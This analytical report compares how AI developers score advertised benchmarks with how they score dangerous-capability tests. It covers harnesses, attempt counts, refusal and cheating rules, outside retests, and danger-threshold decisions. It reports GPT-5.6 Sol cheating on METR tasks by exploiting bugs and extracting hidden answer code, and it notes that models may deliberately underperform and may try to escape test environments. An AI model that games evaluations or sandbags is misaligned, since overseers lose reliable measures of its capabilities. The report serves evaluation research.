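Majority voting avoids this problem. The model answers the same question many times, and the tester scores only its most common answer. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that on the 2025 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, xAI's Grok 3 Beta scored 77.3% with one answer per question and 93.3% with voting over 64 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.0% with one answer, so which model ranks higher depends on whether Grok's score uses voting.

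Google mostly allowed more attempts on its danger tests than on the tests it advertises, the opposite of what a suspicious reader might expect. Its advertised scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro came mainly from single attempts, which is also the default in *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In the cyber danger tests, according to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google gave the model between 10 and 50 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

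However, on one of these cyber tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30 to 50 attempts per challenge and the other models got 10 to 30. If a model solves a challenge on 3% of its attempts, going from 20 attempts to 40 raises its chance of at least one success from 46% to 70%. Some of the improvement Google measured may therefore come from the extra attempts.

### Google DeepMind's recalculated score

RE-Bench tests whether a model can do small pieces of AI research, such as making a training program run faster without changing the model it produces. A score of 0 means the model did no better than a weak starting solution, and 1 means it matched a good solution written by a human expert. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on single attempts. It then recalculated the score to count several attempts, and Google reported the new score of 0.73 in its May 2025 model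 card.

*Gemini 2.5* describes a test in which the model has 32 hours in total, which the tester can divide into 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, and only the best run counts. To reduce the effect of luck, Google carried out 64 of the 45-minute runs, repeatedly drew 43 of them at random and recorded the best score in each draw.

RE-Bench measures how good the best attempt is, whereas the formula for repeated attempts gives only the chance of succeeding at least once, but both results increase with more attempts for a similar reason. For example, a model that scores 0.8 in one run out of ten and 0 in the rest has an average score of 0.08. In 16 runs, it has an 81% chance of getting at least one 0.8, so its best score averages about 0.65.

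Google made an exception for one task, averaging all the runs because the model has no access to its own score there and so couldn't identify its best run.

The recalculated score is probably more informative, because a researcher using the model could also run it several times and keep the best program. Google's method also follows the one RE-Bench's creators used. Other choices also affect scores on this benchmark. On part of it, outside testers once got more than twice the score that Anthropic got with the same Anthropic model.

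Although the score rose almost fivefold, Google still judged Gemini to be below its warning level for AI research. It had set that level above human performance because RE-Bench tasks are short and need little background knowledge. This is a fair reason to set the level high, but Google says only that the level is a specific average score, so readers can't tell how close Gemini came.

### Changing the harness

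ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, and its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations, and Astra's best score there was 99.9%.

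| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

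Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than without those features at maximum effort. Using the features also cost less at every effort level. A tester can therefore spend more money and get a lower score, so the size of the testing budget doesn't show how well the tester brought out the model's abilities.

GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 that July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled, because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and could finish much longer video games. Its staff looked through Sol's attempts and found that the test harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the game's record once it grew too long. OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT, and Sol's score on the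 public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings customers get. ARC Prize wants to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and now publishes both kinds of result. Both positions are reasonable for ranking products, provided nobody mixes the results. But the comparison that spread after Astra's launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used results from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that the outlet had made the same comparison. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra still led by a wide margin, 62.7% to 7.8%.

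For a rule-out claim, the higher score matters more, because an attacker will use whichever harness works best.

OpenAI looked for a fault because the score was embarrassingly low. A low score on a weapons test is good news for the company, so its staff have less reason to search hundreds of failed attempts for a bad setting. Even honest staff would probably find more of the errors that lower advertised scores than of those that lower danger scores.

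### Letting the model run longer

A test with too short a time limit can miss an ability completely. In one of OpenAI's expert assessments, Astra had to find unknown flaws in a web browser and turn them into a working attack. According to OpenAI, Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. It was using the highest effort setting and up to 64 subagents (additional AI agents working on parts of the task). The version of the browser it attacked lacked some security protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

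On other tests, a limit makes little difference. ExploitGym normally gives a model six hours. OpenAI removed this limit for Astra and Sol, but says the change hardly affected their scores because both models are so fast. A tester usually has to run the model for longer to find out whether a limit matters.

### Deciding what counts as a success

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from the same set of runs.

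The estimates differ because Sol often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
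|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust.

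METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it, so this outside conclusion depended partly on the developer's own numbers. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before it was published, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer, who wants the work done properly. It is also defensible in a test of AI research, since a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the research. In a cyber test, however, breaking into the testing system may be evidence of the dangerous skill. ExploitGym gives no credit if a model breaks in through a flaw other than the assigned one, although a real attacker would use whichever flaw worked.

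A refusal can likewise be counted as a failure, left out, or counted as a success. One of the biology tests in the system card for Astra has 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI sets the warning score at 80%. Astra scored 63% if refusals and partial refusals count as wrong, and 90% if they count as right. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, leaves out refused questions in its own tests, which the same system card reports. That rule would give Astra about 86% on OpenAI's test (38 correct answers to the 44 remaining questions).

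OpenAI used the 90%, which was the cautious choice because a refusal is weak evidence of what a model knows. The choice also added little burden, because OpenAI already had its safeguards for the High level in biology. The payoff model predicts that a developer in that situation has little temptation to understate a score.

### The settings for one release

OpenAI tested Astra under different conditions for different purposes. The table combines the settings from its launch post and its system card.

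| Tests | Main settings | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks | Highest score at any effort level; its own harness for ARC-AGI-3 | Advertised |
| Cybersecurity | No production safeguards; results of five attempts combined on ExploitBench; no time limit on ExploitGym | Critical |
| Biology, High level | Normal model, with refusals counted as correct | High |
| Biology, Critical level | Normal model and, on most tests, a version trained to refuse far less | Below Critical |
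| AI research | Five hours instead of ten on PostTrainBench Lite; one graphics processor | Below High |

The cyber tests in both documents used generous settings, and the scores that appear in both match. OpenAI even put the lower SRE-Bench result in its table of advertised scores, 88.0% from one attempt instead of 99.2% from four. It clearly didn't weaken its cyber tests to keep Astra below the threshold.

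The AI research tests are less reassuring. The full version of PostTrainBench gives a model ten hours to train a smaller model, but OpenAI allowed only five. On MLE-Bench Revised, a set of machine-learning competitions, OpenAI used a harness with extra computing time to produce strong reference solutions. It then scored Astra by ranking solutions produced without that harness against the references. This is a sensible way to build a scale, but OpenAI had a stronger method than the one it used to score Astra. A rule-out claim should also account for what Astra could do with the stronger method.

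These choices don't prove that OpenAI wanted a low score. It released the same tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, before it had final results for Astra, and says it tried different prompts and harnesses where relevant. A full ten-hour run would show whether the shorter limit affected the score.

The biology tests show why trying several versions of a model is useful. On a test of predicting how changes affect a human protein, the normal model scored 0.40 and a version trained to refuse less scored 0.35. Training a model to refuse less doesn't always raise its score, and the extra training can damage other skills. OpenAI reported the higher score, which was below its warning score of 0.60.

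### How much effort a rule-out claim needs

A developer that wants a high score to advertise benefits from giving its model many attempts, a well-designed harness and plenty of computing time. A developer that hopes its model will stay below a danger threshold benefits from giving it less help on all three. But to show convincingly that the model cannot do something dangerous, that developer needs to test it under the more generous conditions, because a model that fails even then probably lacks the ability.

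Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper bound on how dangerous a model could be in a particular setting. The tester chooses a measure of risk, designs a similar but safer task, gets the best performance it can from the model on that task, and uses the result to estimate the bound. OpenAI treats its danger scores as lower bounds. To rule out a danger using a lower bound, a developer has to argue that attackers couldn't do much better than its testers did.

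Redwood Research suggests comparing a developer's testers with the people outside who might use its model. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more skill and labour than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. It wouldn't match the whole community of programmers who work on openly available models, but it can read the methods they publish. A developer can't take back weights it has released, but if it keeps the model on its own servers, it can repeat the tests as methods improve and add safeguards if the model turns out to be more capable than the tests showed.

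The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, applies a similar standard. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk of under-elicitation. Their tests have to match both the effort that likely misusers could make and the tools the model will have in normal use. A developer therefore couldn't justify running a danger test with a worse harness than its own product has. The standard still leaves room for judgment, because it depends on who the likely misusers are and how many attempts they could make.

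A developer can also allow for weak testing by setting its warning level well below the danger threshold. Google does this. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for cyberattacks, Google planned more frequent tests and sped up work on safeguards. But Google designed this margin mainly to cover model improvements between rounds of testing. If the next model uses up the margin, none is left for abilities the first test missed.

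### Innocent reasons for a weak test

A thorough test can be expensive. The twelve ARC-AGI-3 runs in the table of harnesses, all of one model, cost about $360,000 in total. A developer pays less to run its own model, but testing uses chips and staff that could be working on its next product.

Testers also run out of time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined whether outsiders could monitor Astra's reasoning. In its summary in the system card, the institute says it couldn't complete its tests on longer tasks and that limited time reduced the depth of its analysis. The institute has no product to sell, so a shallow test doesn't by itself show a commercial motive.

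Security restrictions can also weaken a test. Google left out two of RE-Bench's seven tasks because they needed internet access, which it didn't allow. OpenAI kept ExploitGym offline, partly to make it harder for the model to escape from the test environment. That precaution seems reasonable after the Hugging Face incident, but real attackers have internet access, so an offline test may understate what they could achieve.

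A model can also underperform deliberately, and OpenAI found that it probably wouldn't be able to catch this reliably.

An outsider can't tell from a single weak test whether the company was short of time or didn't want a high score. It would help to compare that test with how the company runs the tests it advertises. If it also gives its coding benchmarks one attempt and a short time limit, saving money is a plausible explanation. If it reruns a disappointing coding benchmark with a better harness but accepts a low score on the first run of a weapons test, it should have to explain the difference.

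## Developers' scores compared with outsiders' scores

A single weak test is little evidence of a developer's motives. Outsiders could provide better evidence by retesting the same model on a capability the developer advertises and on a dangerous one. If the developer exaggerates what it sells and plays down what could bring restrictions, its score should be higher than the outsiders' for the advertised capability and lower for the dangerous one.

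The sign of each gap can mislead, though. Suppose a developer's engineers know their model well enough to get 4 points more out of it than outsiders do on any test, and the company also inflates its coding score by 2 points and understates its weapons score by 3. The coding gap is then +6 and the weapons gap is +1, so the weapons score doesn't look understated. Subtracting the weapons gap from the coding gap gives 5 points, the sum of the two distortions, because the engineers' 4-point advantage is the same on both tests and cancels out. An advantage on only one test, such as a better harness for coding than for biology, would not cancel out.

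For a fair comparison, the developer and the outsider have to test the same version of the model on the same questions, with the same safeguards on. They also have to give it the same number of attempts, the same time and the same tools, and use the same rules for handling refusals and cheating.

Under-elicitation means testing a model with poorly chosen settings, such as a weak harness, so an outsider who copies the developer's settings gets the same low score. The outsider therefore needs to run each test twice, once with the developer's settings to check the reported score and once with the best settings it can find to see what the developer missed. It should put similar extra effort into the coding test and the weapons test. Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this for a frontier model, so the evidence comes from separate retests that used either the developer's settings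 or improved ones.

### Retests of advertised scores

Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, on eight models from different developers and compared its scores with those the developers had published.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
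| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Without Mistral's score, six of the seven gaps are positive and the average is +1.1 points.

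This is too little evidence to show inflation. If each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least six of the seven would be positive about 6% of the time. The average gap is also about as large as its standard error, which is roughly 1.0 if the errors in Epoch's seven scores are independent. A developer could easily gain a point from a slightly better prompt without misreporting anything.

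The data don't rule out inflation either. A single gap between a developer's score and Epoch's had to exceed about 4 to 6 points to count as significant, so a company could have added two points unnoticed. The standard errors may also be too large for comparing the two scores. The developers and Epoch used the same questions, so most of the luck of which questions are on the test should cancel out. Yet on 198 questions, that luck alone gives a score of 73.2% a standard error of about 3.1 points, almost exactly what Epoch lists for Claude Opus 4.1. Comparing the answers question by question would be a more sensitive test, if developers published them.

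A developer can also do relatively little with its harness to improve a score on multiple-choice questions. Epoch warns that its result may not apply to other benchmarks, and some older cases show much larger gaps.

In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick's second place on Chatbot Arena. Meta's announcement mentioned that the entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd. The Arena measured both versions itself, so the difference came from which model Meta submitted, not from how Meta tested it.

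*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before the launch of Llama 4. Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if each measurement is unbiased. If 27 equally good variants had scores with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer, and the Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

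OpenAI's and Epoch's FrontierMath scores for o3 came from different models tested under different conditions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems. Epoch tested the released version the following April and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing time or a different set of problems. ARC Prize said the released o3 wasn't the model OpenAI had shown in December. OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower result close to Epoch's, but headlines reported the higher one.

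Comparable retests from 2026 are harder to find. OpenAI's and ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 are the same when ARC Prize uses OpenAI's features, but differ by 37 points when ARC Prize uses its own standard harness.

Developers' reports rarely include outside scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found third-party evaluations in only eight. Twenty-two of the reports copied at least some rivals' scores from elsewhere, so their comparisons may mix scores from tests run under different conditions.

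### Retests of danger scores

In the clearest gap on a danger test, the developer reported a lower score than the outsider, as split bias predicts. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its new Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, the test of AI research skills, and that the previous version, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, scored 0.21. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Claude 3.6 Sonnet on the same part. The difference of 0.30 between the two scores for Claude 3.6 Sonnet was ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between its two models.

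Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because of differences in its internal infrastructure, and said it aimed to reduce those differences. This explanation may be fair, since METR's method can count the best of several runs, which raises a score considerably. Anthropic ran one of the tasks only four times, although the results varied widely. But Anthropic didn't explain how much each difference affected the scores. It's also unclear whether Anthropic's advertised coding scores would have shown a similar gap.

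A case from 2024 shows that a developer can run weak tests without a self-serving motive. Meta ran a set of cyberattack tests on its own and other companies' models, and concluded from the low scores that such models were unlikely to disrupt cyber exploitation in their present state. When outside researchers let models reason step by step and use tools, one score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta had tested its rivals' models in the same weak way, so the low scores didn't favour its own models in particular. In the next edition of the tests, Meta listed the missing tools as a limitation but kept the method.

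### The same virology test, run by both sides

The closest match from 2026 is on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work. The model must pick every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI reports its own result and SecureBio's, but the two organisations treated refusals differently. The table compares OpenAI's score under three rules for refusals with SecureBio's 57.8%.

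| Treatment of refusals | OpenAI's score | Gap from SecureBio's score |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 55.8% | −2.0 |
| Left out, as SecureBio does | About 60.2% | +2.4 |
| Counted as right | 63.1% | +5.3 |

(The middle score follows from the other two if every refused question had counted as wrong.)

OpenAI's unadjusted score is slightly lower than SecureBio's, as split bias predicts, but slightly higher under SecureBio's rule. The remaining difference could come from the prompts or from the model itself, since SecureBio tested a pre-release version. OpenAI also had nothing to gain from a slightly lower score, because earlier models were already far above its 31% warning level. SecureBio had measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists about 54% for Sol.

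The gap on this test was much larger for the older o3, which scored 59% in OpenAI's testing and 44% in SecureBio's. OpenAI used a version in which the model had to pick a single correct answer (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*), while SecureBio used the harder format it now recommends. SecureBio published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report, and the version OpenAI used also had slightly different questions.

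The easier format gave o3 a higher score but didn't show its improvement over its predecessor, o1. OpenAI measured 59% for both models in that format, which suggested that o3 was no more dangerous. In the harder format, SecureBio measured 35% for o1 and 44% for o3. A score that overstates danger can therefore still reassure readers who mainly look at the change from the last model.

OpenAI's scores for o3 were about 15 points higher than outsiders' scores on both FrontierMath, which is an advertised test, and a danger test. If OpenAI's testing were biased toward high scores on advertised tests and low scores on danger tests, its danger-test score would be lower than the outsiders'. But testing conditions differed so much in both cases that these gaps are weak evidence either way.

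### Cyberattack tests on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, evaluated Astra before its release. The main test was FrontierCyber, in which a model tries to break into real software and hardware that have no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

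| Predicted difficulty | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are only rough predictions, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. On a separate set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten.

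Irregular found that Astra couldn't carry out attacks on fully hardened targets, which have all their protections in place. In one case, Astra got control of a process in a common browser, but the browser's sandbox, which would normally contain such an attack, had been switched off for the test.

OpenAI's own experts found more than Irregular did: in their tests, Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against hardened systems, so a company that wanted to avoid that label could have cited Irregular's result. OpenAI published both results and classified the model as Critical.

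The difference probably came from the test conditions. OpenAI gave Astra web access, subagents and many hours on a few targets. Irregular tested it on hundreds of challenges without public internet access. OpenAI says it reported the flaws to the products' maintainers, but it withheld the products' names, so outsiders can't yet repeat its attacks.

Astra's result suggests that OpenAI doesn't always understate danger, but it doesn't show that the company's danger scores are unbiased, because OpenAI sells cyber skills to security firms and so also had a reason to want a high score. Comparisons are more useful when the developer has placed its model below a threshold.

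OpenAI treated GPT-5.5's cybersecurity capability as High but below Critical, and published findings from three outside testers as well as its own. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios (93%) on OpenAI's simulated networks, but completed the whole attack in only one of ten attempts on one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

These results look very different mainly because of the scoring. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded, so a model that succeeds one time in ten would probably pass. The institute's scenario was also long, with 32 steps that the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours.

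The outsiders' conclusions were close to OpenAI's. The UK institute judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to autonomously attack small company networks with weak security, which falls well short of the Critical level. Irregular thought the model might remove some obstacles to large-scale attacks, which is close to OpenAI's definition of High. Experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, explored the model's cyber skills and saw only a marginal increase over an earlier OpenAI model.

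None of the three contradicted OpenAI's rule-out claim, but none repeated the main test behind it, so they would not have noticed a weak harness in that test. The test was VulnLMP, an internal evaluation in which GPT-5.5 spent days looking for flaws in well-protected software and never produced a complete attack.

### Why few danger scores have an outside match

Epoch could compare eight GPQA scores because the questions are public and anyone can buy access to the models. Tests for dangerous capabilities often use unpublished questions and models that outsiders can't buy access to.

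Developers keep many of their tests for dangerous capabilities private, partly so that the answers don't leak into training data. OpenAI can't share its test of 41 bugs from its own research without revealing how that research works. Outside testers also keep their challenges private, for similar reasons. As a result, developers' and outsiders' scores come from different tasks, as with GPT-5.5.

Even an outsider's scores for one model can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI's system card for Sol reports that a version of the model scored 85% on SecureBio's test of rebuilding published biological AI tools. The later card for Astra reports that Sol scored 69% on the test, using a set of six tasks. If a developer's own score had fallen between those two numbers, it would have been lower than the outsider's score in the first card and higher than the one in the second.

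Safeguards are another obstacle. When SecureBio ran its test of knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest, but those questions may have been easier. OpenAI switched off its filters for SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, but SecureBio had access only from 2 to 9 April. Its three experts spent about 22 hours in total talking to the test models.

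Outsiders who get access still need to know what the developer did. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the STREAM standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. For most of the tests, two researchers scored each criterion separately, then settled their disagreements together with a third. The team also sent its findings to the companies for comment.

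Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by some report, and eight of those were fully met for at least one test. No report even partly met the other seven. These figures combine the best practice from all three companies, so any single test met fewer criteria. The report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test and eight of 22 for another. Claude Opus 4's report met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Gemini's met at most five of 19.

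None of the reports fully described the elicitation, gave an example question or specified what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Outsiders therefore can't copy the developer's settings or tell whether a higher score would have mattered.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have good reasons to withhold details, since a full account of the elicitation could help attackers or competitors. They suggest showing it to an independent third party, which could publicly confirm that the testing was sound. They chose three of the most detailed reports available at the time, so the average developer probably disclosed less in 2025, though reporting may have improved since then.

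Developers' results are harder to interpret when the tests aren't benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimated that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other tests, it found too little information to work out what the results meant.

Outsiders' scores are becoming easier to find, at least in biology. SecureBio now publishes its scores for models from nine companies on a public dashboard, and says it runs its tests with identical configurations. A researcher could compare these scores with the developers' own if the developers used the same questions and scoring rules.

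### Who does the retesting

Outsiders choose what to retest, and large gaps attract more attention than small ones. An outsider that confirms a developer's score may not write about it. The FrontierMath and RE-Bench gaps are memorable partly for this reason, so they can't show how often such gaps occur. Epoch's GPQA comparison is less prone to this problem because Epoch included the best model it had tested from each developer, whatever the gap.

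On danger tests, the developer usually has a say in the selection too, because it decides who gets early access, for how long and to which version. Irregular says it worked with OpenAI on its evaluation and thanks the company for its commitment to testing. SecureBio thanks OpenAI for the opportunity and hopes for more such work. A tester that depends on a developer for access or payment has a reason not to embarrass it, which would tend to shrink any gap between the tester's scores and the developer's.

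Outside evaluators sometimes publish unfavorable results even when a developer has given them access. SecureBio says OpenAI suggested ways to bring out Sol's abilities but let SecureBio choose its own methods. After the release, SecureBio tested Sol's safeguards and reported that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biological requests, compared with over 90% for the best models. Epoch also published a low score for o3 on FrontierMath, although OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation.

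Outsiders can also have reasons to find danger. A company that sells security testing gains customers if AI models look threatening, and a nonprofit that works on biological risks may attract more funding. If such a tester got a higher danger score than the developer did, the tester's score might be the biased one. The retests still have some value, but this gap would be more convincing if several outsiders with different interests found it.

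A developer can also influence what readers learn about an outside test. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's findings on GPT-5.5 says that the model had stronger guardrails than its predecessor. The summary at the start of SecureBio's report says that the model's behaviour was consistent with earlier OpenAI models. It adds that different wording could weaken the model's refusals, which OpenAI's summary doesn't mention. SecureBio may have approved OpenAI's text, and its experts' conversations with the models may support the more favourable comparison. By contrast, OpenAI's account of Irregular's work on Astra includes the same main scores and limits as Irregular's own account.

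An outside retest would be most informative where a developer rates its model just below a danger threshold. For Astra, that area is automated AI research, the only one of OpenAI's three danger categories in which the company rated the model below High. OpenAI's system card includes outside capability tests in biology and cybersecurity, where the company had already accepted stronger safeguards, but none in AI research.

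## When developers declare that a model has reached a danger threshold

Few outsiders can retest a model that is close to a danger threshold, but developers usually publish their own decisions about those thresholds. A developer can conclude that the model hasn't reached a threshold, treat the threshold as reached because the developer can't be sure, or declare that the model has reached it. If commercial interests shape the choice, developers would probably treat a threshold as reached more readily when customers want the skill or when the safeguards already exist.

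The table lists the main decisions from spring 2025 to November 2026. "Related skills" means the developer sold something close to the dangerous ability, such as help with laboratory science or coding.

| Date | Model | Domain | Decision | Main consequence | Skill sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Biology | High ruled out | No High-level safeguards required | Related skills |
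| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Biology | Ruled out | No extra safeguards required | Related skills |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Known biological weapons | Treated as reached, by precaution | Stronger filters and security | Related skills |
| By late summer 2025 | Top models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI | Biology | Treated as possibly reached | Filters and security measures | Related skills |
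| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cyber | Treated as High, by precaution | OpenAI's first High-level cyber safeguards | Yes, within a coding model |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Cyber | Judged too dangerous for general release | Restricted access | To selected organisations |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyber | Critical not ruled out | Some work paused | Not yet released |
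| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | Declared Critical | Monitoring and limited access | To approved defenders |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Novel weapons | Ruled out, with some uncertainty | Same biological safeguards as before | Related skills, to vetted users |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AI research | High ruled out | No High-level safeguards required | Related skills |
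| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Novel weapons, AI research | Both ruled out | Same biological safeguards as before | Related skills |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | AI research | Ruled out for this model, with uncertainty | Released | Related skills |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic's overall progress | AI research | Declared met, from forecasts | Anthropic is still working out the implications | Related skills |

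### Strong scores with reassuring conclusions

In spring 2025, OpenAI concluded that o3 was below the High level in biology, though close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 scored so high that the test could measure little further improvement. On the other three, it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI didn't explain why a model with those scores was below High.

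OpenAI's conclusion could still have been right. Written questions don't test manual skill, and a model that handles short tasks well may lose track of a project that lasts for weeks. But if those were its reasons, OpenAI needed evidence about manual work or long projects, which these four scores couldn't provide.

Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests and concluded that the model couldn't yet help reliably with the most difficult stages of making a weapon. Google didn't compare the scores with those of human experts, so readers couldn't tell whether it thought Gemini was weaker than an expert, or as good as one and still safe.

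Cyber tests raised the same problem, because OpenAI didn't say how well a model would have to do on professional-level hacking challenges to count as dangerous. It said its models hadn't done well enough, yet its Deep Research system had solved 70% of the challenges without internet access.

Anthropic published warning levels for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what the levels meant or which tests decided the outcome. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that one biology test had become so easy that it could no longer rule out danger. When it reported the same test for its Claude 4 models, it left out that caveat and said only that the models were below the warning level.

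These are examples of generous interpretation, and in each case the unexplained step led to fewer safeguards.

### From "can't" to "might"

By late summer 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all accepted that their strongest models might help people make biological weapons. They now argued that their models were safe because filters would block dangerous answers and security would stop anyone from stealing the weights.

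In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day. It treated Opus as possibly dangerous and concluded that Sonnet was not. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet was less capable than Opus, but a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous.

A company's decision to treat a threshold as reached doesn't show how much it will spend on safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published outlines of their filters and some evidence that these worked. Google published very little, and xAI wrote that it had "filters" without explaining what they were. Shortly before Anthropic had to meet its own security standard, it narrowed this so that the standard no longer required protection against many insiders, such as employees who could request access to systems that process the weights. A developer can therefore spend less when it crosses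 a threshold by changing what the threshold requires.

Biology filters probably also lost developers few sales, because few customers ask about dangerous pathogens. Cyber filters affect more customers, since programmers look for flaws in their own code every day. OpenAI nevertheless treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. It did so as a precaution, without claiming proof that the model had reached that level.

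### Astra's 25 days of uncertainty

OpenAI moved much faster with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, the company says it concluded only the night before that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of test results, and had not finished testing.

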